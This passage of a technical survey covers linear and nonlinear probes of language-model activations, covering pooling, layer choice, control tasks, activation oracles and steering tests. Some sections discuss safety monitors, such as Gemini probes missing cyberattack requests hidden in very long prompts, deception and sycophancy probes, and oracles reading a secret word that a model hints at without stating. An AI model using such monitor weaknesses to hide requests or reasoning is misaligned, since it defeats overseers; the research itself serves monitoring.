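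The hierarchical rule's advantage over the last token was larger than these averages on concepts of medium difficulty, at 0.04 to 0.11. The hardest concepts lower every rule's average, possibly because of a problem unrelated to pooling. Several had AUROCs of about 0.39 to 0.41, well below the 0.5 expected from a probe with no information. Their negative examples were rewritten copies of the positive ones. If cross-validation put the two versions in different folds, the probe trained on a near-copy of each test passage with the opposite label, which could explain the scores below 0.5.

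"Max pooling" can also mean taking the largest value of each coordinate across tokens and scoring the resulting vector. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) uses this method to detect environmental, social and governance topics. It worked best for social and governance topics, while the last token worked best for environmental ones.

### Prompts of up to a million tokens

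Length matters most when a probe has to find a short harmful request in a very long prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google researchers trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on long prompts that were mostly code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Several of their designs pass each activation through a small MLP before pooling, which gives a vector yⱼ for token j. Their new design, MultiMax, has several learned vectors v₁, …, v_H, called heads. Each head finds the token that scores highest for it, and the probe adds up these maxima:

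score = maxⱼ(v₁·yⱼ) + … + maxⱼ(v_H·yⱼ).

| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MLP, attention pooling | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MLP, MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MLP, attention within 10-token windows, then maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| MLP, attention pooling, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

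The first two rows show the effect of pooling most clearly. The researchers trained the moving-average probe with mean pooling and changed only how they combined its token scores at test time, which cut the share of missed attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%. The attention probe still missed 87.9%, although it is nonlinear at every token, so the mean-pooled linear probe mainly lacked a suitable pooling rule.

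Attention pooling fails on long texts because its weights must sum to 1. Suppose the harmful token's score, q·x (or q·y after an MLP), is 7 higher than every other token's, so its weight is e⁷ ≈ 1,097 times theirs. It then gets 52% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 0.12% in a text of 900,000. Training on long prompts can teach the probe to widen the score gap, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold. Taking the maximum over short windows gave similar error rates without any long training prompts.

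The miss rates also depend on the thresholds, which the researchers set using short prompts. A mean-pooled score tends to shrink when more harmless text surrounds the attack, so a lower threshold might catch some of the missed attacks. The researchers say that MultiMax also generalised to long inputs better than mean-pooled MLPs, but their main results table has no row for these MLPs.

A direction's performance also depends on how well the scoring rule matches the way the direction was fitted. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), directions fitted on last-token activations did worse in every case when scored by the maximum over all tokens. The paper attributes this to the mismatch between fitting and scoring, and leaves open how well directions fitted on all tokens would do. The Gemini moving-average probe avoided part of this mismatch because it was trained with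 mean pooling over every position.

### One layer or several

The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of decoder. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained probes at every layer of six chat models for six yes-or-no tasks. Their tuned logistic regression averaged 86.6% accuracy at the layer with the best validation score, compared with 81.9% across all layers. On the CounterFact dataset, the gap for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was 11 points (80.0% against 68.8%).

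The best layer varies by target. Bajwa and Poesio selected layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. They chose each layer with a mean-pooled difference-of-means probe and tested all their probes at that layer, which they acknowledge gives the probe used for selection a slight advantage.

Combining layers avoids having to pick one and can average out noise. Suppose two layers each give a score that separates the classes by one standard deviation, for an AUROC of 0.76. If their errors are independent, adding the scores raises the AUROC to 0.84. In a real model the gain is usually smaller, because each layer adds to the same residual stream, so much of the previous layer's noise carries over.

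Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, combined layers in three steps.

1. At each layer, they fitted a predictor to the last-token activations.
2. They extracted one or more directions from each predictor and measured how far the activation lay along them.
3. They joined the measurements from all layers into one short vector and fitted a final predictor to it.

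With one direction per layer, the final predictor for a 32-layer model takes 32 inputs. It would take 131,072 if it used all 4,096 numbers in each layer's activation.

### A nonlinear search for linear directions

To find the directions, Beaglehole and colleagues used recursive feature machines (RFMs). An RFM starts as a kernel method that measures the distance between activations x and z as

√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)),

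where M is a matrix that initially treats all directions alike. After fitting the predictor, the algorithm computes its gradient g at each training activation, which shows how the prediction changes as each coordinate changes. It then replaces M with the average of ggᵀ and fits the predictor again. Differences along directions that affect the prediction now count for more. After a few rounds, the leading eigenvectors of M are the directions that affect it most.

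If the predictor is a weighted sum with weights w, its gradient is w everywhere, so the method returns the single direction w. For the XOR target y = x₁x₂, the gradient is (x₂, x₁). M, averaged over the four points, weights both coordinates equally, so the method finds the plane on which the target depends. A linear final predictor would still fail on those two coordinates.

The next table gives accuracy at detecting hallucinations with Llama-3.1-8B, except in the last row, where the task was to sort queries likely to cause hallucinations into six types. In the columns for all layers, the same method found the directions and made the final prediction.

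| Dataset | Linear regression, best layer | RFM, best layer | Linear regression, all layers | RFM, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions | 92.0% | 91.6% | 92.9% | 93.8% |
| HaluEval, general | 78.6% | 82.0% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| FAVA | 62.6% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 68.4% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 68.6% | 70.2% | 63.7% | 64.5% |

On the first three datasets, combining layers raised the accuracy of linear regression by 0.9, 5.4 and 3.5 points. Then replacing linear regression with RFMs changed accuracy by +0.9, −0.3 and +2.3 points. Combining layers therefore accounts for more of the total improvement than the nonlinear method. On HaluEval-Wild, combining layers lowered accuracy by about 5 points, but each test set had only 50 examples, so the uncertainty is about as large as the drop.

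Beaglehole and colleagues note that the best probe on each of the four datasets included an RFM. But four of the eight linear and RFM designs they compared included one, so some of these wins could be luck. For detecting toxic messages with a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the best of the eight designs used linear regression at both stages, with an F1 of 0.754, compared with 0.751 for RFMs at both.

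The work later appeared in *Science* in February 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. Finding a concept's directions and steering with them took fewer than 500 training examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026).

### Tuning the penalty of a linear probe

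In Lee's hallucination experiments, a stronger penalty alone moved a linear probe ahead of an MLP. Gao and colleagues found a similar effect across their six tasks with RAPTOR, which is ordinary logistic regression with a tuned ridge penalty. For each model, layer and task, they rescaled every coordinate to a variance of 1, chose the penalty strength with the highest validation accuracy, and refitted the probe on the training and validation data together. They compared RAPTOR with logistic regression that used a preset penalty, with the difference of means, and with xRFM, a nonlinear method based on RFMs. All four methods used the last token's representation.

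| Probe | Accuracy at best layer | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 82.68% | 74.70% |
| Logistic regression, preset penalty | 83.56% | 78.33% |
| xRFM | 86.37% | 81.88% |
| Logistic regression, tuned penalty (RAPTOR) | 86.64% | 81.85% |

At the best layer, xRFM beat the probe with the preset penalty by 2.8 points but trailed the probe with a tuned penalty by 0.3 points. xRFM and the tuned probe are practically tied, since xRFM still did better in 19 of the 36 combinations of model and task. The benefit of tuning varied widely. On Llama-3.1-70B, tuning raised accuracy at recognising hate speech from 72.6% to 79.0%, but accuracy on statements about cities was 99.9% with or without it.

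Tuning the penalty also made the probe's direction more stable. Gao and colleagues repeatedly discarded a random fifth of the data, refitted the probe and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting directions. The median across 18 combinations of model and task was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 with the preset penalty. Any two samples shared about 80% of their examples, so directions from separate datasets would probably agree less. The difference of means was less accurate than both the tuned and preset probes but more stable on average, so stability alone is a poor reason to prefer a probe.

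The difference of means and the preset penalty took the least computing time per layer. RAPTOR took longer because it searches over penalties, but it was substantially faster than xRFM.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

To attribute a difference in scores to linearity, a researcher has to hold pooling, layer choice and tuning budget fixed.

Linear and MLP probes should be compared using the same pooling rule, in both training and testing. For long prompts, this means building four probes by combining linear or MLP token scores with mean or max pooling. If the MLP outperforms the linear probe under both pooling rules, linearity matters. If max pooling beats mean pooling by a wide margin for both types of probe and the MLP adds little, pooling was the problem.

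Researchers should choose each probe's layer from the same candidates and by the same rule, using that probe's own validation scores. Testing both probes at the layer chosen for one of them favours that probe. If one probe combines layers, the other should too.

Giving both probes the same number of tuning trials is fair only if the settings suit each of them. The Gemini researchers trained a linear probe on public datasets with settings meant for much larger probes, and its median AUROC was 0.81. Ordinary logistic regression had reached 0.94 in Kantamneni's earlier work. The Gemini researchers' attention probe reached 0.975, so it led their badly tuned linear probe by 0.16 but the logistic regression by only 0.03. Even that smaller lead can't be attributed to nonlinearity, because the attention probe could read every token and the logistic regression read only the last.

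Random restarts also count towards the budget. The Gemini researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe that did best on validation data. Compared with a typical starting point, this lowered test error only from 0.064 to 0.062 for the mean-pooled linear probe, but from 0.076 to 0.045 for one windowed attention probe. A study that gives its MLP many restarts should therefore give its linear probe a similar number of trials with different penalties, which can help it more than restarts do.

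## If a nonlinear probe succeeds, is it reading the model or solving the task itself?

If an MLP beats a linear probe with the same tokens, layers and tuning budget, the activations contain something the linear probe missed, but the MLP may have computed the answer from it. An activation almost always identifies the text that produced it. With enough labels, a large enough probe could therefore learn to recover the words and compute the grammar itself, and its score would be little evidence of what the model had computed.

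### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can learn on its own. It pairs each real task with a control task that has the same inputs and possible outputs but arbitrary answers. For part-of-speech tagging, the control task randomly assigns each word one of 45 tags. ELMo, the model being probed, can't have learned these tags, so accuracy on the control task shows how much the probe can memorise. The paper defines selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

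Their second task was to find each word's grammatical parent. In "the dog barked", the parent of "dog" is "barked". For the control version, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of three rules for choosing its parent: the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. Because the task involves scoring pairs of words, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores activations x and z as xᵀAz and is linear in each when the other is fixed.

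| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Grammatical parent | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical parent | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Grammatical parent | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

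On parts of speech, the large MLP beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points and learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its lead could come from memorising words. Hewitt and Liang favour linear and bilinear probes for this reason, and because these were fairly selective without tuning. The MLP with 10 hidden units was almost as accurate as the one with 1,000, so the larger one had far more capacity than the task needed.

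The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The MLP often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, though the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two cues, "looks plural" and "is a name", into a category that ELMo may not have assigned.

Hewitt and Liang's recommendation is harder to justify for finding grammatical parents, because MLPs were the most accurate probes on that task. Even after they chose each probe's settings with selectivity in mind, the best MLP was more accurate than the bilinear probe (92.8% versus 91.0%). They concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure, and that an MLP may be the better choice for such tasks.

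Low selectivity shows that a probe can memorise words, but it may not have done so on the real task. Memorising words would not be enough to find grammatical parents, since "dog" has different parents in different sentences. For a more direct test, Hewitt and Liang compared the trained ELMo with a version that had random weights in the layers that use context. On the random version, the MLP still found 86.5% of the parents, about 6 points fewer than on the trained layer, while the bilinear probe lost almost 10 points. Most of the MLP's accuracy therefore didn't depend on anything those layers had learned.

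### The case for the best available probe

Pimentel's team, whose estimates for BERT appear above, argued that a probe should be as powerful as possible. Let T be the label and R the activation. A probe's average log loss, in bits, equals the uncertainty about T that remains once R is known, plus a penalty for the probe's imperfect predictions. The penalty, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is never negative. It follows that

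I(T; R) = H(T) − loss + KL ≥ H(T) − loss,

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation. Every probe thus gives a lower bound on the information in the activations, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. If H(T) is 3.6 bits, a linear probe with a loss of 0.4 shows that the activations contain at least 3.2 bits, and an MLP with a loss of 0.3 shows that they contain at least 3.3. Choosing the linear probe would only make the estimate worse. In this sense, Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer.

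They also object to the control tasks. Real words can be ambiguous, but in the control task each word has a single tag, so a lookup table solves it. Maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language partly means having memorised its words. On the mistake with "Systems", they reply that the MLP made fewer mistakes overall, so a simpler probe would mislead researchers more often.

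Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, used the same equation to defend Hewitt and Liang. They point out that a low loss can result from more information in the activations or from a probe that fits better. Because the KL term can't be negative, a better fit never makes the activations seem to contain more information than they do, but differences in fit can distort comparisons between layers. If layer A contains 3.0 bits and the probe misses 0.5 of them, while layer B contains 2.8 and the probe misses 0.1, layer B will seem to contain more, at 2.7 bits to 2.5.

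Zhu and Rudzicz also compared selectivity with Pimentel's alternative, the gain, which keeps the real labels and replaces the activations with a less informative input. They argue that the two criteria have nearly the same error and so lead to the same choice of probes. But across more than 10,000 probe settings, the Spearman correlation between the criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. This is far too low to use one criterion in place of the other, although the accuracy and log-loss versions of each criterion correlate about as weakly.

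The two sides are answering different questions. Pimentel and colleagues ask how much information is present. For a whole sentence, we know the answer in advance, because activations that identify the sentence contain all the information it carries about its grammar. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well English text determines its grammar, which is a fact about English, not BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and recommend that future work define "ease of extraction" instead.

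Hewitt and Liang ask how easily a probe can extract a property from a representation, or how much of the computation the model has already done. V-information defines this precisely for a stated family of probes. The right probe depends on the claim. To find out whether an attacker could recover a user's gender from stored activations, researchers should use the strongest probe they can train, because any method of recovery counts. To claim that a model has parsed a sentence by layer 10, they need a probe too weak to parse the sentence itself, which should succeed on the layer 10 activations but fail on the input.

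### Why linear probes don't escape the problem

A linear probe only takes a weighted sum, which can't do much computation, but a network that has learned nothing about the target may already have computed enough for the probe to succeed. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) proves that a large enough set of random features makes any sufficiently smooth target linearly readable.

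A random feature is a fixed nonlinear function of the input with randomly drawn parameters. Suppose each feature's value stays between −K and K, and the target equals a weighted average over all the features that could be drawn. Let R² be the mean squared weight in that average (not explained variance), which is small for smooth targets and large for intricate ones. A network with d random features contains a random sample of them. Averaging the sampled features with the same weights gives a linear probe whose expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, just as a poll's error shrinks as more people are asked.

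For k targets, the total squared error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ).

With K = 1, R = 2 and one target of variance 1, 800 random features are enough for an explained variance of 0.9 with 95% probability. The theorem guarantees only that good weights exist, and training on a small dataset may not find them. For an intricate target such as whether a statement is true, R could be so large that the guarantee is useless at realistic sizes.

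In a practical example, Kutluozen and colleagues also generated simple drawings of four people and two animals and trained linear probes to predict 12 position coordinates. The explained variance was 0.93 on the image-recognition network ResNet-50, 0.95 on the same network with random weights, and 0.995 on the image itself, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The score of 0.93 is therefore not evidence that ResNet-50 learned to locate objects.

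For DINOv3, a vision transformer, training did raise the linear probe's score, from 0.66 on a random network to 0.91 on the trained one. With a fixed ridge penalty, the random network had scored only 0.33, which made the benefit of training look more than twice as large. The probe's penalty therefore needs to be tuned as carefully for the control network as for the network under study.

### From a linear probe to a linear world model

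Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish a readable factor from one that dominates the activations. In what they call a linear world model, the activation f(x) is mostly a linear function of the factors z(x):

f(x) = Wz(x) + μ + ε(x),

where μ is a constant and ε is a remainder that is uncorrelated with the factors and has little variance. They propose three tests.

Reverse predictivity is the share of an activation's variance (R²) that a linear regression on the factors explains. Suppose an activation has 100 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and two of them are the factors. A probe recovers the factors perfectly, but the reverse R² is 0.02. Two factors can account for at most two dimensions, so the reverse R² can't exceed the share of variance in the top two principal components. Dividing by this ceiling makes different networks easier to compare.

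Spectral concentration measures whether the factors occupy the directions in which the activations vary most. For r factors, the researchers take the top r principal components, rescale them to equal variance, and compute how much of that variance the factors explain.

The transfer test fits a probe under one condition and applies it under another, such as a different drawing style.

They checked the tests on a simulation with two factors. A fixed random transformation turned the factors into 256 numbers, which were fed into a small network with 1,024 output coordinates. Some networks kept their random weights. Others were trained to output the factors through a linear readout, with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

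| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Forward R² outside the range used for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 | Close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | 1.000 | About 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

An ordinary probe score doesn't distinguish these three networks. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay raises the reverse R² because reading a factor from a low-variance direction takes large weights, and penalising those weights pushes the factors into higher-variance directions.

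Trained vision models fall between the extremes. On the drawings, DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.19, or 31% of its ceiling, compared with 0.02 and 4% for random weights. When the drawing style changed, its probes' predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.46 on average, compared with 0.10 for random weights. For 40 attributes of celebrity photographs, trained models reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, and models with random weights reached 7% to 11%. Larger versions of DINOv3 had better forward scores but lower reverse scores, perhaps because they represent more besides these positions.

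A model can represent a factor and still have a low reverse score. A general-purpose model has to represent many other things, which lowers the score, and a factor stored on a circle also scores low. In Lee's hallucination experiments, the mean shift accounted for less than 3% of the variance, yet a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.95.

A high reverse score also does not show that a model has learned anything. On images of a single object against a plain background, DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.11 when trained and 0.67 with random weights, and the raw pixels reached 0.84. Position, size and colour explain most of the differences between such images, so a network that barely changes its input scores well. The transfer test also has exceptions, as ResNet-50's probes transferred better when the network had random weights. All three tests need an untrained network for comparison, and Kutluozen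 and colleagues have not yet tried them on language models.

### Choosing nonlinear probes by symmetry

If neither linear nor nonlinear probes are safe by default, researchers need another principle for choosing among them. Lee and Kondor consider two language models whose scores for every possible next token match on every input. They prove that, under mild conditions, the models' last-layer activations can differ only by a change of coordinates h′ = Ah + b, where A is an invertible matrix. They argue that, because the choice of coordinates is arbitrary, a property that a family of probes can read in one set of coordinates should also be readable by that family in the other.

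Linear probes meet this requirement because a weighted sum of the old coordinates is also a weighted sum of the new ones, plus a constant. A probe restricted to 50 chosen products of coordinates does not, because each product becomes a mixture of many products in the new coordinates. When Lee and Kondor changed the coordinates but kept such a probe limited to the 50 products chosen in the old ones, its R² fell to −18.3, whereas a full quadratic probe carried over exactly.

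Their second requirement is simplicity. A fixed, finite number of coefficients should describe every probe in the family, and the sum of any two probes should also belong to the family. They prove that only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet both requirements. An MLP meets the symmetry requirement because its first layer can absorb any change of coordinates, but it fails simplicity because adding two MLPs with 256 hidden units can produce one that needs 512. Fitting can break the symmetry even for linear probes, because a ridge penalty depends on how the coordinates are scaled.

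Because a full quadratic probe needs millions of coefficients, Lee and Kondor suggest a cheaper version with a single product:

f(x) = (v₁·x + b₁)(v₂·x + b₂) + w·x + c.

The single-product probe has only about 12,300 coefficients for an activation with 4,096 coordinates. One test of it was to predict whether a subject and a verb agree in number. The inputs were 60 scores, obtained by applying 30 linear probes for grammatical features to each of the two words. On Pythia-410m, a linear probe of these scores had an AUROC of 0.755, a full quadratic probe 0.872 and the single-product probe 0.955. The full quadratic probe fitted its training data almost perfectly, so it probably did worse than the single-product probe because it overfitted.

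Lee and Kondor paired subjects and verbs from different sentences, so Pythia never processed the two words together, and only the probe could have compared them. Their result is therefore not evidence that Pythia tracks agreement. Even a small probe that respects the symmetry can solve a task by itself if the task needs only one multiplication. Its advantage over an MLP is that a researcher can see what it contributed, which here was the product of two linearly readable quantities.

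The symmetry is exact only at the last layer. Lee and Kondor note that middle layers may have different symmetries, which could justify other families of probes.

### A language model as the probe

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations, and it is about as far from a simple probe as a decoder can get. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a question preceded by some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, they add one of the other model's activations, v, to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

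h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The oracle trains on about a million examples, which include questions about a hidden system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations.

The best evidence that oracles read the model comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who tested an oracle on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. The word wasn't in the prompt, so an oracle that only reconstructed the prompt could not have done this.

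Many other tests don't rule out reconstruction. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier method of the same kind on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. The method answered 64% correctly using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, and the ordinary Llama model did equally well using the original text and no activations. When they trained a separate model to turn the activations back into text and gave Llama only that text, the average was again 64%. When the decoder had knowledge that the probed model lacked, it often answered from that knowledge.

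In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda built tests in which nearby text doesn't help. In one test, a model reasoned about puzzles that were either complete or missing a key fact. The researchers inserted the same neutral words into both kinds of reasoning and gave the oracle only the activations at those words. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing. The activations almost certainly differed, because the earlier text did, so the oracle seems to have relied on the inserted words themselves.

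In another test, the researchers edited a model's earlier reasoning so that the model reconsidered its answer for a new reason. The oracle identified the new reason in 8 of 15 cases, each time by restating a word that appeared just before the activations. On topics censored in China, oracles given no activations did at least as well as oracles given them. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running every evaluation without activations as a standard check.

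An oracle's failure to answer may also reflect its training rather than missing information in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained several oracles in the same way, except that their activations came from different models. An oracle trained on activations from a model with a secret word very rarely recovered that word.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles also tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On one sycophancy test, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but its AUROC was 0.83 when they compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". They argue that this bias explains most of the poor results on such tasks. But Jakkli's team had already measured an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60 for sycophancy, on just 20 prompts. The two tests differ, and some of the 0.83 could come from clues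 in the model's written reasoning.

Bauer's team has better evidence that oracles read more than text. They asked why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. Given activations from the last 50 tokens, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5, higher than Qwen3-8B scored from reading the full text. Given only the last activation, the oracle scored 1.26.

They also wrote new training questions about how a model's reasoning would continue, chosen so that the answers would be hard to infer from the text so far. These questions alone raised the oracle's score on a set of tests from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.44. However, oracles trained further on specific tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

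## Does the model use the direction a probe finds?

A linear probe can pass every control and still find information that the model's later layers don't use, because the probe's score only measures what the activations contain. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

### Why reading and moving a signal take different directions

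Suppose an activation has two coordinates with the same noise in both:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise.

If x₁ is the signal plus noise and x₂ is the same noise alone, the perfect linear decoder is x₁ − x₂, which cancels the noise and leaves the signal. This decoder weights x₂ as heavily as x₁, although x₂ contains no signal. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trace the point to neuroimaging, where Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014 that a decoder can give a large weight to a channel that carries no signal.

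As with the "cat" and "happy" features earlier, the direction that reads the signal, (1, −1), differs from the direction the activation moves when the signal rises, (1, 0). Taking the difference of means between high-signal and low-signal examples gives the direction (1, 0), and so does multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. If the signal has variance s and the noise has variance n, the matrix has rows (s + n, n) and (n, n), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (s, 0).

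The later layers may respond to yet another direction. For example, the output might depend on x₁ + x₂, which equals the signal plus twice the noise. The signal would then affect the output, although the model would be using it poorly. Adding the probe's direction (1, −1) to the activation, or projecting it out, leaves the sum unchanged, while adding (1, 0) raises the sum by 1. A researcher who tested only the probe's direction would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the signal.

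### Steering, removal and swapping

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. If the output changes as predicted, the later layers respond to that direction. They may not respond to it in normal use, because adding a large multiple can produce activations that no text would produce.

Removal deletes the activation's component along a direction for every input. If behaviour gets worse, the model was using something along that direction, though not necessarily the property the probe was trained to predict. If behaviour doesn't change, the model may have another copy of the information. Amnesic probing (Elazar et al., 2021) was an early test of this kind. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, credit it with showing that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the information matters to the model's behaviour. Steering and removal can also give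 conflicting results, as they did for Gemma's preferences.

Swapping takes the component from another input. The researcher runs the model on a base prompt and a source prompt, then replaces the base activation's component along a unit vector v with the source's:

a′ = a_base + (v·a_source − v·a_base)v.

The swapped component always has a value that some real input produced, and we can predict the effect of the swap precisely. If v carries the year of birth, swapping in the component from someone born in the 1980s should make the model say that a person born in the 1920s was born in the 1980s. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find the v for which these predictions are most accurate.

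### An accurate probe with no effect on the model

Emneby and colleagues ran this birth-year experiment on Llama-2-7B. They used 8,000 prompts, each a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so that the next digit the model produced was the decade. They fitted probes to the layer 8 activation at the end of the name. They then swapped in a source person's value along each probe's direction and measured the squared distance, in decades, between the model's expected answer and the source person's decade.

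| Direction | Probe's squared error (target variance = 1) | Squared error after swapping | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The error is also 13.7 without any swap, so swapping along the least-squares direction had almost no effect. Swapping along the ridge regression direction roughly halved the error and came close to DAS. But the answers were typically still 2.7 decades off, compared with 3.7 without a swap, so neither direction gives full control over the answer.

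Least squares can give large weights to directions in which the activations hardly vary, even when those directions are unrelated to the target. For each principal component of the activations, the least-squares weight is c/σ², where c is the component's covariance with the target and σ² is its variance. In a sample of n examples, a component unrelated to the target has a chance covariance of about σ/√n, so its weight is about 1/(σ√n). With 8,000 examples, that is 0.011 for a component with σ = 1 and 1.1 for one with σ = 0.01.

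The lower-variance component's weight is 100 times larger, but it multiplies a smaller coordinate, so both components add equally little to the predictions. Components like it still dominate the probe's direction because their weights are larger. Ridge regression shrinks the weights of low-variance directions most, so the penalty of 10,000 used for the table's ridge result cuts the lower-variance component's weight to about 0.0001 and the other's to 0.005.

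On Llama, an ordinary validation set would have exposed the problem. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the data, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 in training to 0.38 on the held-out data, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The stronger evidence that a probe can decode new data well without its direction affecting the output comes from a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The network has to track the probability of each state to predict the next symbol well. A least-squares probe recovered these probabilities on held-out data with about a tenth of the ridge probe's error, but its direction had almost no effect on the output.

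That example is extreme, though. The least-squares probe fitted to all the possible sequences had 91.5% of its squared weight on one direction with a variance of 10⁻¹⁸. Variation that small is within the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, so the result may partly reflect numerical precision.

Emneby and colleagues also helped the ridge probe by choosing its penalty, from about a dozen candidates, by the error after swapping. On Llama, too strong a penalty made the swaps less effective again. Most studies choose the penalty by validation accuracy, as Gao's team did for RAPTOR, and the experiment doesn't show how well a probe chosen that way would steer. Still, each candidate's weights were fitted only for decoding, so the probe's direction is unlikely to have ended up 26° from the DAS direction by chance in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

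### Restricting a probe to directions that affect the output

Shafran and Geva tried to get a better steering direction by limiting where the probe could look. They measured a concept by q, the total probability that the model gives to words that express it. For a small push along a direction, the change in q is approximately the product of three quantities:

- Capacity is how unevenly the push changes the scores of the possible next tokens, with likely tokens counting for more.
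- Responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), which is largest when q is 0.5.
- Alignment is the correlation between the score changes and whether each token belongs to the concept.

If a push raises the scores of the concept's tokens by a small amount and leaves the other scores unchanged, alignment is 1 and capacity is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's tokens. The effect is then proportional to q(1 − q), so the same push has 250 times as much effect when q is 0.5 as when q is 0.001. A direction can therefore appear to have no effect just because the test prompts made the concept very unlikely.

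Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the total. Shafran and Geva then trained linear probes whose weights were restricted to the 128 directions with the highest average capacity for each concept and layer. These "causal probes" detected 50 concepts with a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. They were better at steering, which was scored by combining how strongly the text expresses the concept with how fluent it is. The median score rose by 118% on Gemma, 57% on Qwen, 23% on Mistral and 17% on Llama.

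So most of what an ordinary probe detects can also be read from directions that affect the output, though the probe isn't trained to favour them. But the causal probes often only matched the difference of means, which is much simpler to compute. For steering, the difference of means is therefore the baseline for more elaborate probes, even though it is often worse at detection.

There may also be no single best direction for a concept. Shafran and Geva computed the most effective direction separately for different texts. On most of the models, the directions for the same concept had a cosine similarity below 0.2, and a direction taken from another text kept at most 40% of its alignment. Pushing a representation along a direction affects the output through many components whose influence varies with the text, so the best direction can vary even though, as Saurez proved, a fixed component reads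 a feature along the same direction in every context.

### Medical errors that steering does not correct

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tests whether a readable error signal can be used to correct the errors. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of about 10,000 multiple-choice medical questions ten times. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model got the same question right in at least 60% of its attempts, which suggests that it had the necessary knowledge.

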